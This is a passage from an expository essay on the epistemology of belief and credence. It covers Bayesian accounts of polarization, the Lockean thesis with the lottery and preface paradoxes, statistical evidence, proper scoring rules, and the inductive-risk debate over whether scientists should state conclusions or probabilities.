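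In their model of the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues suppose that Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and thinks most experts disagree with her. She also thinks that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, but only half the time when the experts are wrong. One study on each side, in a given order, then has a probability of 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.09 if they are right. Since she expects the experts to be wrong if the death penalty deters crime, the mixed evidence raises her credence to 0.88. Bob, whose beliefs are the reverse of hers, goes from 0.2 to 0.12.

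Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment don't rule out that people reasoned like this. Because anyone can invent background beliefs that make a change of mind look rational, they also ran an experiment in which they controlled the beliefs. They showed 417 people recruited online how common each of four diseases was. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more confident in their first judgement, because the result against it pointed to a rare disease and was probably a mistake.

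When participants also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent of a control group whose test results should have cancelled out. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident, which was wrong. Participants' background beliefs affected how they changed their minds in the way Bayes' rule implies, but many participants didn't follow the rule.

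*Rational Irrationality* uses the same kind of model to study beliefs about climate change. In its experiment, people learned how widely scientists agree that humans are warming the climate, and a small group of American conservatives became less convinced that humans are. The third factor in the model was distrust of climate scientists. Someone who thinks scientists are colluding would expect them to agree, so their agreement fits the conspiracy. This inference can be sound even if the belief behind it is badly mistaken.

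In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a limit to all these explanations. A person who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to become more confident, because their credence now must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how probable each is. Before the test, Dr A's credence is 0.70, and she gives a high cholesterol result a probability of 0.63. That result would raise her credence to 0.91, and a normal one would lower it to 0.34. The weighted average is 0.63 × 0.91 + 0.37 × 0.34, or 0.70.

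Real polarization is often predictable. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst notes that people sort themselves into like-minded places, jobs and social networks, and can often guess how this will shift their opinions. On the standard Bayesian view, if Dr A could foresee becoming surer of disease 1, she should be surer already. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, so that people can't be sure what credence it supports, but his account gives up one of the standard Bayesian assumptions. Someone who keeps them all has to treat a foreseeable drift towards their own side as a sign that they are misreading the evidence or seeing only part of it.

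## Is believing something the same as giving it a high probability?

A doctor can use Bayes' rule to raise their credence that a patient has strep throat from 0.5 to 0.95, but will probably just tell the patient "I believe you have strep throat." To infer a probability from this, the patient would have to know how belief relates to confidence. The simplest answer is that people believe whatever they give a high enough probability.

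The American philosopher Richard Foley called one version of this answer the Lockean thesis, because John Locke had hinted at it. The thesis is that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, distinguishes this claim about rationality from Foley's claim about psychology, which is that to believe something is just to be sufficiently confident of it. "Sufficiently" means with a credence above some threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out that the threshold must be higher than 0.5, because it should be more reasonable to believe a claim than its negation. Philosophers agree on little else about the threshold. Some let it rise when more is at stake, which would make belief depend on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

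### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, published the best-known objection in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, a person should believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same of every other ticket. Combining these beliefs leads to the conclusion that all the tickets will lose, but the person knows that one will win.

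Raising the threshold doesn't avoid the contradiction. Buchak notes in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that it arises for any threshold t below 1 in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. If the threshold is 0.9999, 10,001 tickets are enough.

David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) concerns an author who believes every claim in her book but also believes that at least one of them is false. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, and she has checked each one carefully enough to have a credence of 0.99 in it. The probability that all of them are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she writes in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake.

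Both puzzles assume that someone who rationally believes several claims can rationally believe all of them together. Silva points out that they challenge different halves of the Lockean thesis. Many people hesitate to say they believe that a particular ticket will lose, which suggests that a high credence is not enough for belief. The author's beliefs seem reasonable, and if she can rationally combine them, she can rationally believe her whole book with a credence of 0.37, so a high credence isn't necessary either.

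### Saving the threshold

The most common reply is to drop the rule that beliefs combine. The risk of error adds up, so a person can reasonably believe each of many claims but not that all of them are true. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all of them are true is only 0.28.

If believing something means giving it at least a certain probability, a person can believe every premise of a valid argument and still not be justified in believing its conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a physicist has a credence of 0.9 in a theory and 0.9 in the independent assumption that her instrument works. She believes both, and she can see that together they predict a certain reading. But the probability that both are true is 0.81, so unless something else supports the prediction, she should not believe it. To know how far she can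 trust an argument, she has to keep track of how many premises it has and how probable each one is. She does this with her credences, and also knowing which premises she believes doesn't help her.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both the threshold and the rule. On his theory, a rational person believes only claims whose high probability is stable. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) defines a claim as stable if its probability would stay above the threshold after the person learned anything logically consistent with it. "Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability would drop to 0.5 if the person learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The same is true of every other ticket, so the person should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the contradiction does not arise.

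Hans Rott, another philosopher, criticised this theory as too sceptical. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.95 that her patient has strep throat, and she also knows about the lottery. She then learns that either the patient does not have strep or ticket 17 will win. This doesn't rule out strep, but "no strep" had a probability of 0.05, while "strep, and ticket 17 wins" had a probability of 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095. Her credence in strep therefore falls to 0.00095 / 0.05095, or about 0.02. So her belief that the patient has strep is not stable, although the lottery has nothing to do with the patient. Leitgeb answers that what people may believe depends on which possibilities they are distinguishing at the time, and the doctor can ignore the lottery. This also means that a ticket holder who thinks only about whether her own ticket wins may believe that it will lose, but must give up the belief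 when she starts to think about the other 999 tickets.

Roger Clarke identifies belief with a credence of 1, but only relative to a context. While the doctor is working out the dose, she sets aside the possibility that the patient has something else, and her credence in strep is 1. If the patient asks whether it could be a virus, the context changes and her credence falls to 0.95. This view lets people combine their beliefs without trouble, because if each claim has probability 1, so does their conjunction. But in the usual theory, someone with a credence of 1 in a claim should bet anything on it, and no evidence can make them less sure. In her exchange with Clarke, Staffel accepts a version of the view, but thinks it requires a new account of how people should update their credences. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that the view isn't viable. She thinks the category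 of belief is vague, which would explain why nobody can find the exact threshold.

### What does belief add to credence?

These repairs assume that we need a theory of belief as well as a theory of credence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan asked why, and his question is known as the Bayesian Challenge. Suppose a man loses 1 point if he carries an umbrella and 10 if he gets soaked. His credence that it will stay dry is 0.8, which is high enough for him to believe that it will. If he acts on this belief, he leaves the umbrella at home, and his expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Carrying it would lose him only 1 point, so a decision based on his credences would be to take it. The challenge is a dilemma, because belief is superfluous when it leads to the same action as credence, and when the two lead to different actions, he does better to follow his credence.

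Some philosophers have concluded that we can do without belief. Richard Jeffrey thought that Ramsey's theory of credence had kept everything of value in the older idea. On this credence-only view, the lottery and the preface are not puzzles. The ticket holder has a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose and 0 that all of them will, and doesn't also have to decide what to believe. The view is simple, but it makes the ordinary practice of believing, asserting and arguing look like a mistake or a rough shorthand.

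Kaplan's opponents reply that belief does some jobs that credence can't, such as making reasoning manageable. A doctor who keeps twenty yes-or-no questions open has 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations of answers to consider. If she takes ten of the answers as settled, about a thousand combinations remain. But philosophers dispute whether only belief can do this. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* reports that Dinges argued in 2021 that credences can simplify reasoning too, and rejects the claim. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* (2025) objects that Staffel's account of how beliefs simplify the updating of credences requires as much computation as full Bayesian updating. It proposes instead that beliefs about which claims influence which others simplify reasoning by letting a person ignore the rest.

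In *No Credences in Active Reasoning*, Ballarini draws on experiments in which people knew that several possibilities were open but tended to reason from only one at a time. She argues that people deliberate using beliefs about probabilities rather than credences. Kaplan could accept this, since a shortcut that people need may still be a poor guide to what is rational.

Timothy Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues against equating belief with high probability in a way that doesn't depend on human limitations. He imagines Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets. She knows that her chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether she will lose. Her ticket wins. Williamson says that she was unlucky but not mistaken, since the chance of losing really was 0.9999. Someone who believed that the ticket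 would lose was mistaken, so Lottie's credence of 0.9999 was not a belief that it would lose.

Williamson thinks that to believe something outright is to be disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. Lottie, who has a lottery ticket, relies on the premise that her chance of losing is 0.9999, not on the premise that she will lose. If she relied on the second premise, she might as well throw the ticket away. Williamson also describes a juror who becomes more confident of the defendant's guilt as the evidence comes in, but puts off believing it until she has heard the closing arguments.

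A defender of the Lockean thesis could answer that Lottie did believe she would lose, and was just less surprised than other people when she won. This answer seems strained for Lottie, but less so for a weather forecast. A man who gives a 0.95 probability to a dry day and gets rained on would probably admit he had been wrong.

### Beliefs about probability, or two separate attitudes?

On the belief-only view, credence is a kind of belief, so a credence of 0.9 in rain is just an outright belief that the probability of rain is 0.9. Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson developed a version of this view in 2020, and Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci defended a new one in 2026. One objection is that small children and animals seem to be more or less confident of things without having any beliefs about probabilities.

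Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, raises another problem. A gambler could bet heavily on a horse and tell everyone she is confident, while admitting that the evidence is against it. This description makes sense, but it wouldn't if confidence were the same as a belief about what the evidence supports. Schwarz also notes that if they were the same, decision theory would use only beliefs about probabilities. He doubts that there are any beliefs that don't come in degrees, just as nobody asks how strong desires relate to desires that have no strength.

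*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) treats belief as having no degrees and confidence as a feeling that accompanies it. Ramsey remarked that people's firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling, which counts against this view.

Dualists hold that belief and credence are both real and that neither reduces to the other. Jackson defends this view in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* and asks how far the two can diverge. In practice they can diverge widely, as when a jealous man can't stop believing that his partner is unfaithful, although he admits that it is improbable. It is harder to say how far they can diverge in a rational person. Dualism's main weakness is that it leaves this open, so it doesn't by itself solve Kyburg's puzzle, which is about which combinations of belief and credence are reasonable.

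### Blue buses and stolen phones

Buchak's cases are the best evidence that a rational person's beliefs do not simply follow their credences. In a standard example from legal scholarship, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. She can't tell which company owns it, but she can prove that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the city's blue buses and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. Most courts would not find the Blue Bus Company liable on this evidence alone. Buchak compares this with a crash involving a green bus in a city where two companies run equal numbers of green buses. In that case, an eyewitness who is right 75 percent of the time names the Green Bus Company. She makes the same comparison for a phone stolen from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present.

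| What happened | Evidence | Credence | Is belief reasonable, according to Buchak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bus hit a car | The Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of blue buses | 0.80 | No |
| Green bus hit a car | A witness who is right 75 percent of the time | 0.75 | Yes |
| Phone stolen | Men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones (a stipulation) | 0.91 | No |
| Phone stolen | A witness who is right 90 percent of the time saw Jake take it | 0.90 | Yes |

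In each pair, belief is reasonable only in the case with the lower credence, although the stakes are the same. No threshold can produce this pattern, and the argument doesn't rely on the rule that beliefs combine. Buchak adds the case of a woman on a game show who believes, with credence 0.95, that she won't win, because another contestant who hates her will choose the winner. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide it instead. Her credence that she won't win rises to 0.99, but she no longer believes it outright.

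Buchak's explanation is that the witness's report probably depends on what Jake did. If Jake had not taken the phone, the witness probably would not have said he did, but Jake would still have been a man. Credences don't capture this difference, because probabilities alone generally can't distinguish a cause from a correlation.

Buchak tests whether statistical credences are more fragile by adding a new witness, right 75 percent of the time, who names the other company. The statistical credence, in the Blue Bus Company, falls from 0.80 to 0.57. The credence in the Green Bus Company falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the statistical credence falls slightly less.

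Several philosophers have used the idea that statistics alone don't justify belief to solve the lottery puzzle. On this view, nobody should believe that a given ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. The idea doesn't help with the preface puzzle, because the author has ordinary evidence for each of her claims.

*Statistical Evidence* (2022) disputes these verdicts, arguing that such evidence should be enough, on its own, for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. One reason to be sympathetic is that the witness's 75 percent is also a statistic, obtained by testing witnesses in other cases. But courts may have practical reasons for their reluctance to rely on statistics alone. If they always went by market share, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every unidentified accident and the Red Bus Company for none, however badly its drivers drove.

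The cases seem stronger for blame than for belief in general. Buchak argues that holding people responsible requires belief, because a credence of 0.91 that Jake is a thief gives nobody the right to blame him, even a little. But suppose a doctor has to treat one patient on a ward and knows only that 96 percent of the patients there have strep throat. If the patient had all four Centor signs and a positive test, her credence would be about the same, and she would prescribe the same antibiotic. It is hard to say whether she lacks a belief when she has only the ward statistic, and Kaplan would ask what difference the belief would make.

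In a case that Jackson describes, Martin Smith goes further in separating belief from statistics. A witness who is right 85 percent of the time says that a Blue Bus Company bus hit someone. You then learn that the company ran only 5 percent of the buses in that area that day. The prior odds are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, so the probability that the witness is right is about 0.23. Smith thinks you can rationally go on believing the witness. This seems wrong, because you would be relying on a claim that you know is probably false. Even if a base rate is not enough to justify a belief, it may be enough to undermine one.

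### How much does "I believe" claim?

So far "belief" has meant outright belief. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that the everyday word means something much weaker, and that a person needs less evidence to believe a claim than to assert it. In an example of theirs that Jackson retells, a horse has a 48 percent chance of winning a race, and neither of its two rivals has a chance above 30 percent. It seems reasonable to believe that the favourite will win, though it would be rash to assert it. If so, a person can reasonably believe something that is more likely false than true, and even a probability threshold of 0.5 for belief is too high.

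Part of their case is about grammar. "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that the speaker believes it won't, but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it won't. Words for strong attitudes tend to behave like "certain", so "believe" seems to express a weak one. People can also say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" without contradicting themselves.

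In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke replies that English has other everyday expressions for belief that fail these tests. "Convinced" looks like one, since "I'm not convinced it will rain" doesn't mean "I'm convinced it won't". So even if "believe" and "think" are weak, ordinary speakers also have the stronger concept that epistemologists write about. This seems right, so both sides can be correct, but about different attitudes.

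Weak beliefs in two claims don't combine into a belief that both are true. Someone might believe that a favourite with a 48 percent chance will win today's race, and that a similar favourite will win tomorrow's. If the races are independent, they should give both favourites winning a probability of only 23 percent. Philosophers who want to keep the rule that beliefs combine therefore need the strong concept, but an expert who says "I believe" may be using the weak one.

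### Assertions, bets and scores

Someone who says "the bridge is safe" reports her state of mind and also vouches that the bridge is safe. Other people may ask how she knows, repeat the claim on her authority, and blame her if they rely on it and the bridge falls. Most philosophers who write about assertion think that people should assert only what they know. The lottery example supports this view, since it would be wrong to tell a friend flatly that his ticket has lost before anybody has seen the result, even if the probability that it lost is 0.9999.

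Speakers can reduce this commitment. Clarke lists sentences ranging from "maybe the cat is on the mat", through "probably", to "the cat is definitely on the mat". Williamson distinguishes two ways of using a probability word. "Probably she is in Spain" is a tentative claim that she is in Spain, and the speaker has guessed wrong if she is in France. "It is probable that she is in Spain" is a firm claim about the probability, and it can be true even if she is in France. "I believe she is in Spain" can likewise be a cautious way of saying that she is, or a report about the speaker that is true as long as the speaker is sincere.

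De Finetti measured a person's credence in a claim by the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. This works only if the person is willing to bet. Williamson mentions someone who refuses to bet on religious grounds and yet may be highly confident that gamblers go to hell.

A scoring rule avoids the need for someone to take the other side of the bet. It gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the probability they reported and on what happened. The best-known one is named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is:

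Brier score = (reported probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry.

Suppose her credence in rain is p and she reports q. The score she should expect is:

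p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

She can't change p × (1 − p), which reflects her own uncertainty. The other part, (q − p)², is zero if she reports her real credence and positive otherwise. So reporting her real credence gives her the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. We could instead use the plain distance between the report and the outcome as the penalty. Here is what a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 should expect under each rule:

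| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the distance rule, she does best to pretend that she is certain.

The Brier score gives forecasters only a weak incentive to avoid small misstatements of their credences. A forecaster who reports 0.75 when her credence is 0.7 worsens her expected score by 0.0025. If her credence that a lottery ticket will lose is 0.999 and she reports 1, she worsens it by a millionth of a point. Another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the reported probability, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports 1 for a claim that turns out false. The argument for honesty also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, exaggerating may improve her chance of winning.

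What a person asserts can therefore differ from the probabilities they report under a scoring rule. Lottie would report 0.9999 for "my ticket will lose" but would not assert it. A witness to the green bus crash might assert "it was the Green Bus Company" with a credence of 0.75. Assertion depends partly on whether the speaker has the right kind of evidence and is willing to take responsibility for the claim, and neither affects the score. The woman who wrote the 100-claim book asserts every claim in it, yet she would report a probability of only 0.37 that they are all true.

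### What can a listener infer?

If an expert sincerely says "I believe X", a listener can usually infer that she thinks X is more likely than any alternative she has in mind, but on the weak meaning of "believe", the listener can infer nothing more. Unless both people are using an agreed scale that ties words to probabilities, the listener can't infer a number, because the expert could say "I believe" with a credence of 0.48 that a horse will win or 0.99 that a diagnosis is correct. Nor can the listener infer that she would act on X without checking it.

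"I don't believe X" is no easier to interpret. It may mean that the speaker thinks X is false or that she hasn't made up her mind, and in the second case she may still be very confident that X is true. The juror waiting for the closing arguments could truthfully say that she doesn't yet believe the defendant is guilty, while having a credence of 0.95 that he is.

Listeners should be careful when combining someone's beliefs. If an expert says she believes each of twenty independent claims and has a credence of 0.95 in each, the probability that she is right about all of them is about 0.36. A listener whose plan depends on all twenty being true is relying on something the expert probably doesn't believe.

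It can also be unclear what someone believes. The philosopher of science Patrick Maher thinks it is reasonable to accept the best current theories while giving each a low probability of being literally true, since so many earlier theories proved false. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false. A physicist who says she believes a theory may mean only that it is a very good approximation, and she may give that a probability close to 1.

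When several experts say they believe a claim, listeners may not learn how much support it has. In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson discusses David Christensen's case of a doctor who is 0.97 confident that a dose is correct and an equally able colleague who, working independently, is 0.96 confident. Both can tell a patient that they believe the dose is right, though their numbers make the colleague seem slightly less sure. Averaging those numbers would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965, but Christensen thinks she should become more confident. If both started at 0.5 and used separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.999. The patient can't tell from "we both believe it" whether the evidence was separate or the second doctor merely trusted the first.

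*I hear you feel confident* argues that we track other people's beliefs as bare representations of the world, but track their confidence much as we track their emotions. If so, a nervous expert and a calm one who say the same words with the same credence could leave listeners with different ideas of how sure they are.

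## Should experts state conclusions or only probabilities?

A patient who hears "I believe you have strep throat" has to guess how sure the doctor is. If the doctor says "There is a 95 percent chance that you have strep throat," the patient doesn't have to guess, but somebody still has to decide whether 95 percent is high enough to act on. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should make that decision or leave it to the people they advise.

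### Rudner's argument

Many scientists accept the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. The ideal allows values to affect which problems scientists study and which experiments they may perform on people, but not what they conclude from the evidence.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this ideal in a short paper. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "as"), dismissed the usual complaint that scientists are only human and can't help having preferences, because a defender of the ideal can reply that good scientists keep their preferences out of their work. His own argument concerns something that he thought every scientist has to do:

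1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner pointed out that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought about the problem in that way.

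Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." He agreed with Rudner that values help set the standard for acceptance, but he insisted that they are never evidence, so wanting the drug to be safe does nothing to show that it is.

Rudner gave no formula for the standard, but we can derive one by choosing the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the drug is safe. A company that sells it risks selling a poison, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of false acceptance. A company that withholds it risks withholding a safe drug, with an expected cost of p × the cost of false rejection. Selling is better when:

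p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If selling a poison is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe drug, the threshold is 0.99.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he discusses the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to know whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the probability is 0.97, the physician's threshold is 0.99 and the vet's is 0.9. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis endangers the child, and one who rejects it deprives the monkey of an adequate vaccine. Always using the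 strictest threshold doesn't help, because the scientist would then reject the hypothesis. The scientist can serve both of them by reporting 0.97 and letting each decide.

The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may use in thousands of different decisions. No single number could measure how bad it would be to accept the law wrongly.

Rudner might say that people have to accept hypotheses in order to act, since a child is either inoculated or not. Jeffrey answers with the example of a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as not. If falling in would be as bad as skating would be good, she should skate. She doesn't need to be certain that the ice will hold, or to treat it as certain.

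Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and even then it would be hard to put into practice. It also doesn't look much like science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach a probability to them. He thought these difficulties might be a reason to reject his proposal, but not to accept Rudner's.

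### Is a probability just another conclusion?

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.97 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.97. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does accepting this one. If the scientist instead assigns a probability to that hypothesis, the same argument applies again.

Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right about what goes on in a scientist's mind. Someone who thinks that 70 cents is a fair price for de Finetti's one-dollar ticket has a credence of 0.7 and needn't have accepted any hypothesis about their credences, so the regress never starts. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey anew, using epistemologists' theories of rational belief. Dressel (2022) argues that an ideal Bayesian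 scientist wouldn't have to make value judgements, although she sometimes should.

Rudner's argument would also face a regress if every judgement depended on values. Hudson argues that the arguments against value-free science work only if some judgements are free of values. To weigh how serious an error would be, for example, a scientist has to estimate how probable the error is. If every estimate required her to weigh the seriousness of a further error, she could never make a first estimate.

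Rudner was right about publishing, though, because publishing a number is an action with consequences. Suppose a scientist reports that the vaccine is safe with probability 0.985, when another month of tests would have raised the figure to 0.995. The physician, whose threshold is 0.99, withholds a vaccine that she should have used. So a scientist deciding when to stop testing and publish has to consider what people will do with the number.

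This leaves values a smaller role than Rudner gave them. The early report misleads only people whose thresholds are between 0.985 and 0.995, and the vet would use the vaccine either way. If the scientist had said "the vaccine is safe", she could have misled everyone whose threshold is above the probability.

### Can science set its own standards?

The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but by standards that come from science itself. He objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, according to Henschen (2021) in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* Levi held that only decisions about action depend on moral values, and that a scientist, as a scientist, has to decide only what to believe. A botanist can conclude that a mushroom is edible and still refuse to feed it to a child. Henschen thinks that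 later critics have not refuted Levi or Jeffrey.

Particle physics fits Levi's view well. By convention, physicists claim to have discovered a particle only if the p-value is below about 1 in 3.5 million. They are this strict because they search for signals in many places and have seen weaker ones disappear, not because a mistaken claim about something like the Higgs boson would physically harm anyone.

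Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, also defend value-free standards, which they base on reliability. Critics say that without social values any threshold is arbitrary. Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that this is a problem for anyone who thinks we can know things without being certain, and that social values don't solve it. For example, the threshold formula gives 0.99 if poisoning someone is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe drug, and 0.984 if it is 60 times as bad. It is hard to see how anyone could show that either figure is correct.

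Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, objects that a scientist who follows a convention could abandon it if the stakes were high enough, so by keeping it she shows that she thinks they are not. This is a good point about drug trials, where the usual 5 percent significance threshold may be too lax or too strict. For the Higgs boson, the judgement that little is at stake is so easy that it hardly matters whether we call it a value judgement.

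Levi's distinction is harder to maintain in public. When a toxicologist announces that she believes a chemical is harmless, people will use it, even if she meant only to report her belief.

### The rat-liver slides

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument and extended it to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. She argues that scientists, like everyone else, have to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and that they can make mistakes in choosing methods, describing data and interpreting results. The people who use the research usually don't see these decisions, so they can't weigh the risks themselves.

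Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave it to rats for two years and published their results in 1978. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours. Robert Squire examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of rats with tumours according to each reading:

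| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 group used a newer system for classifying liver changes, but its members still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who counts none will make it look safer, and people may be harmed. Douglas thinks pathologists have to take these consequences into account when they classify doubtful slides.

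Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would not fully solve this problem. At the two higher doses, dioxin had visibly poisoned the livers, so pathologists could recognise those slides. Most of the borderline growths were also in those groups, so a strict or lenient habit would affect the groups unequally even if the pathologists could not tell the doses apart.

A regulator's view of the 1990 reading depends partly on how she compares the treated rats with the untreated ones. At the dose of 10, it gives the smallest absolute increase in tumours of the three readings, about 16 percentage points, compared with 30 in 1978 and 35 in 1980. But it gives the largest relative increase, because its tumour rate for untreated rats was so low. Tumours were 7.7 times as common at that dose as in the untreated group, compared with 3.8 times in 1978 and 2.9 times in 1980. Maine relaxed its rules after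 the 1990 reading.

In all three readings, the lowest dose caused no increase. Some toxicologists conclude that dioxin is harmless below a threshold dose. Others assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero, and point out that a study with 50 rats in each group can't detect a small risk. By the usual formula, a study would need about 15,000 rats in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 10 to 11 percent. Douglas reports that a study with 200 rats costs about $3 million. At that rate, two groups of 15,000 would cost roughly $450 million. Scientists therefore have to choose an assumption without that evidence. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

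Douglas's examples show that a scientist can't always leave value judgments to others, but they don't show that she should tilt doubtful cases towards the error she fears less. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that if we care about the consequences, individual scientists shouldn't be the ones to weigh them. One reason to agree is that a pathologist doesn't know what others will do with her counts. If she errs on the side of caution, a regulator may add a safety margin without knowing that her counts already include one.

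### Hedging until nobody doubts it

The philosopher Gregor Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), accepts much of this but denies that scientists have to choose. He argues that they would have to rely on values if they could give only plain answers, such as "dioxin is safe below this dose", but that they can weaken what they say until it is beyond reasonable doubt. In the dioxin case, they could report all three readings of the slides, give results with and without a threshold dose, and say that nobody knows which assumption is right. The public should then be able to rely on the report as it relies on the statement that plutonium is toxic.

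Betz wants experts to keep values out of their findings because elected politicians, not experts, should set a society's goals. Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require scientists to give probabilities. If they know only that certain outcomes are possible, they should say only that. His example is the guidance on reporting uncertainty used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

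Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to decide whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that some statements, such as "We do not know whether there is a threshold", are so weak that no practical doubt about them remains.

This answers Douglas's objection, but the standard of reasonable doubt comes from criminal law, where it depends on the cost of errors. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold formula requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 0.91, to convict. Betz could reply that nobody seriously doubts that plutonium is toxic, whatever the costs of error, but few statements about dioxin are that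 certain.

Hedging can also make a claim less useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, including one between saying more and hedging more. "Dioxin may cause cancer at low doses" is almost certainly true but almost useless to a regulator. Someone has to decide how much certainty to give up for a more useful statement, based on what the regulator needs.

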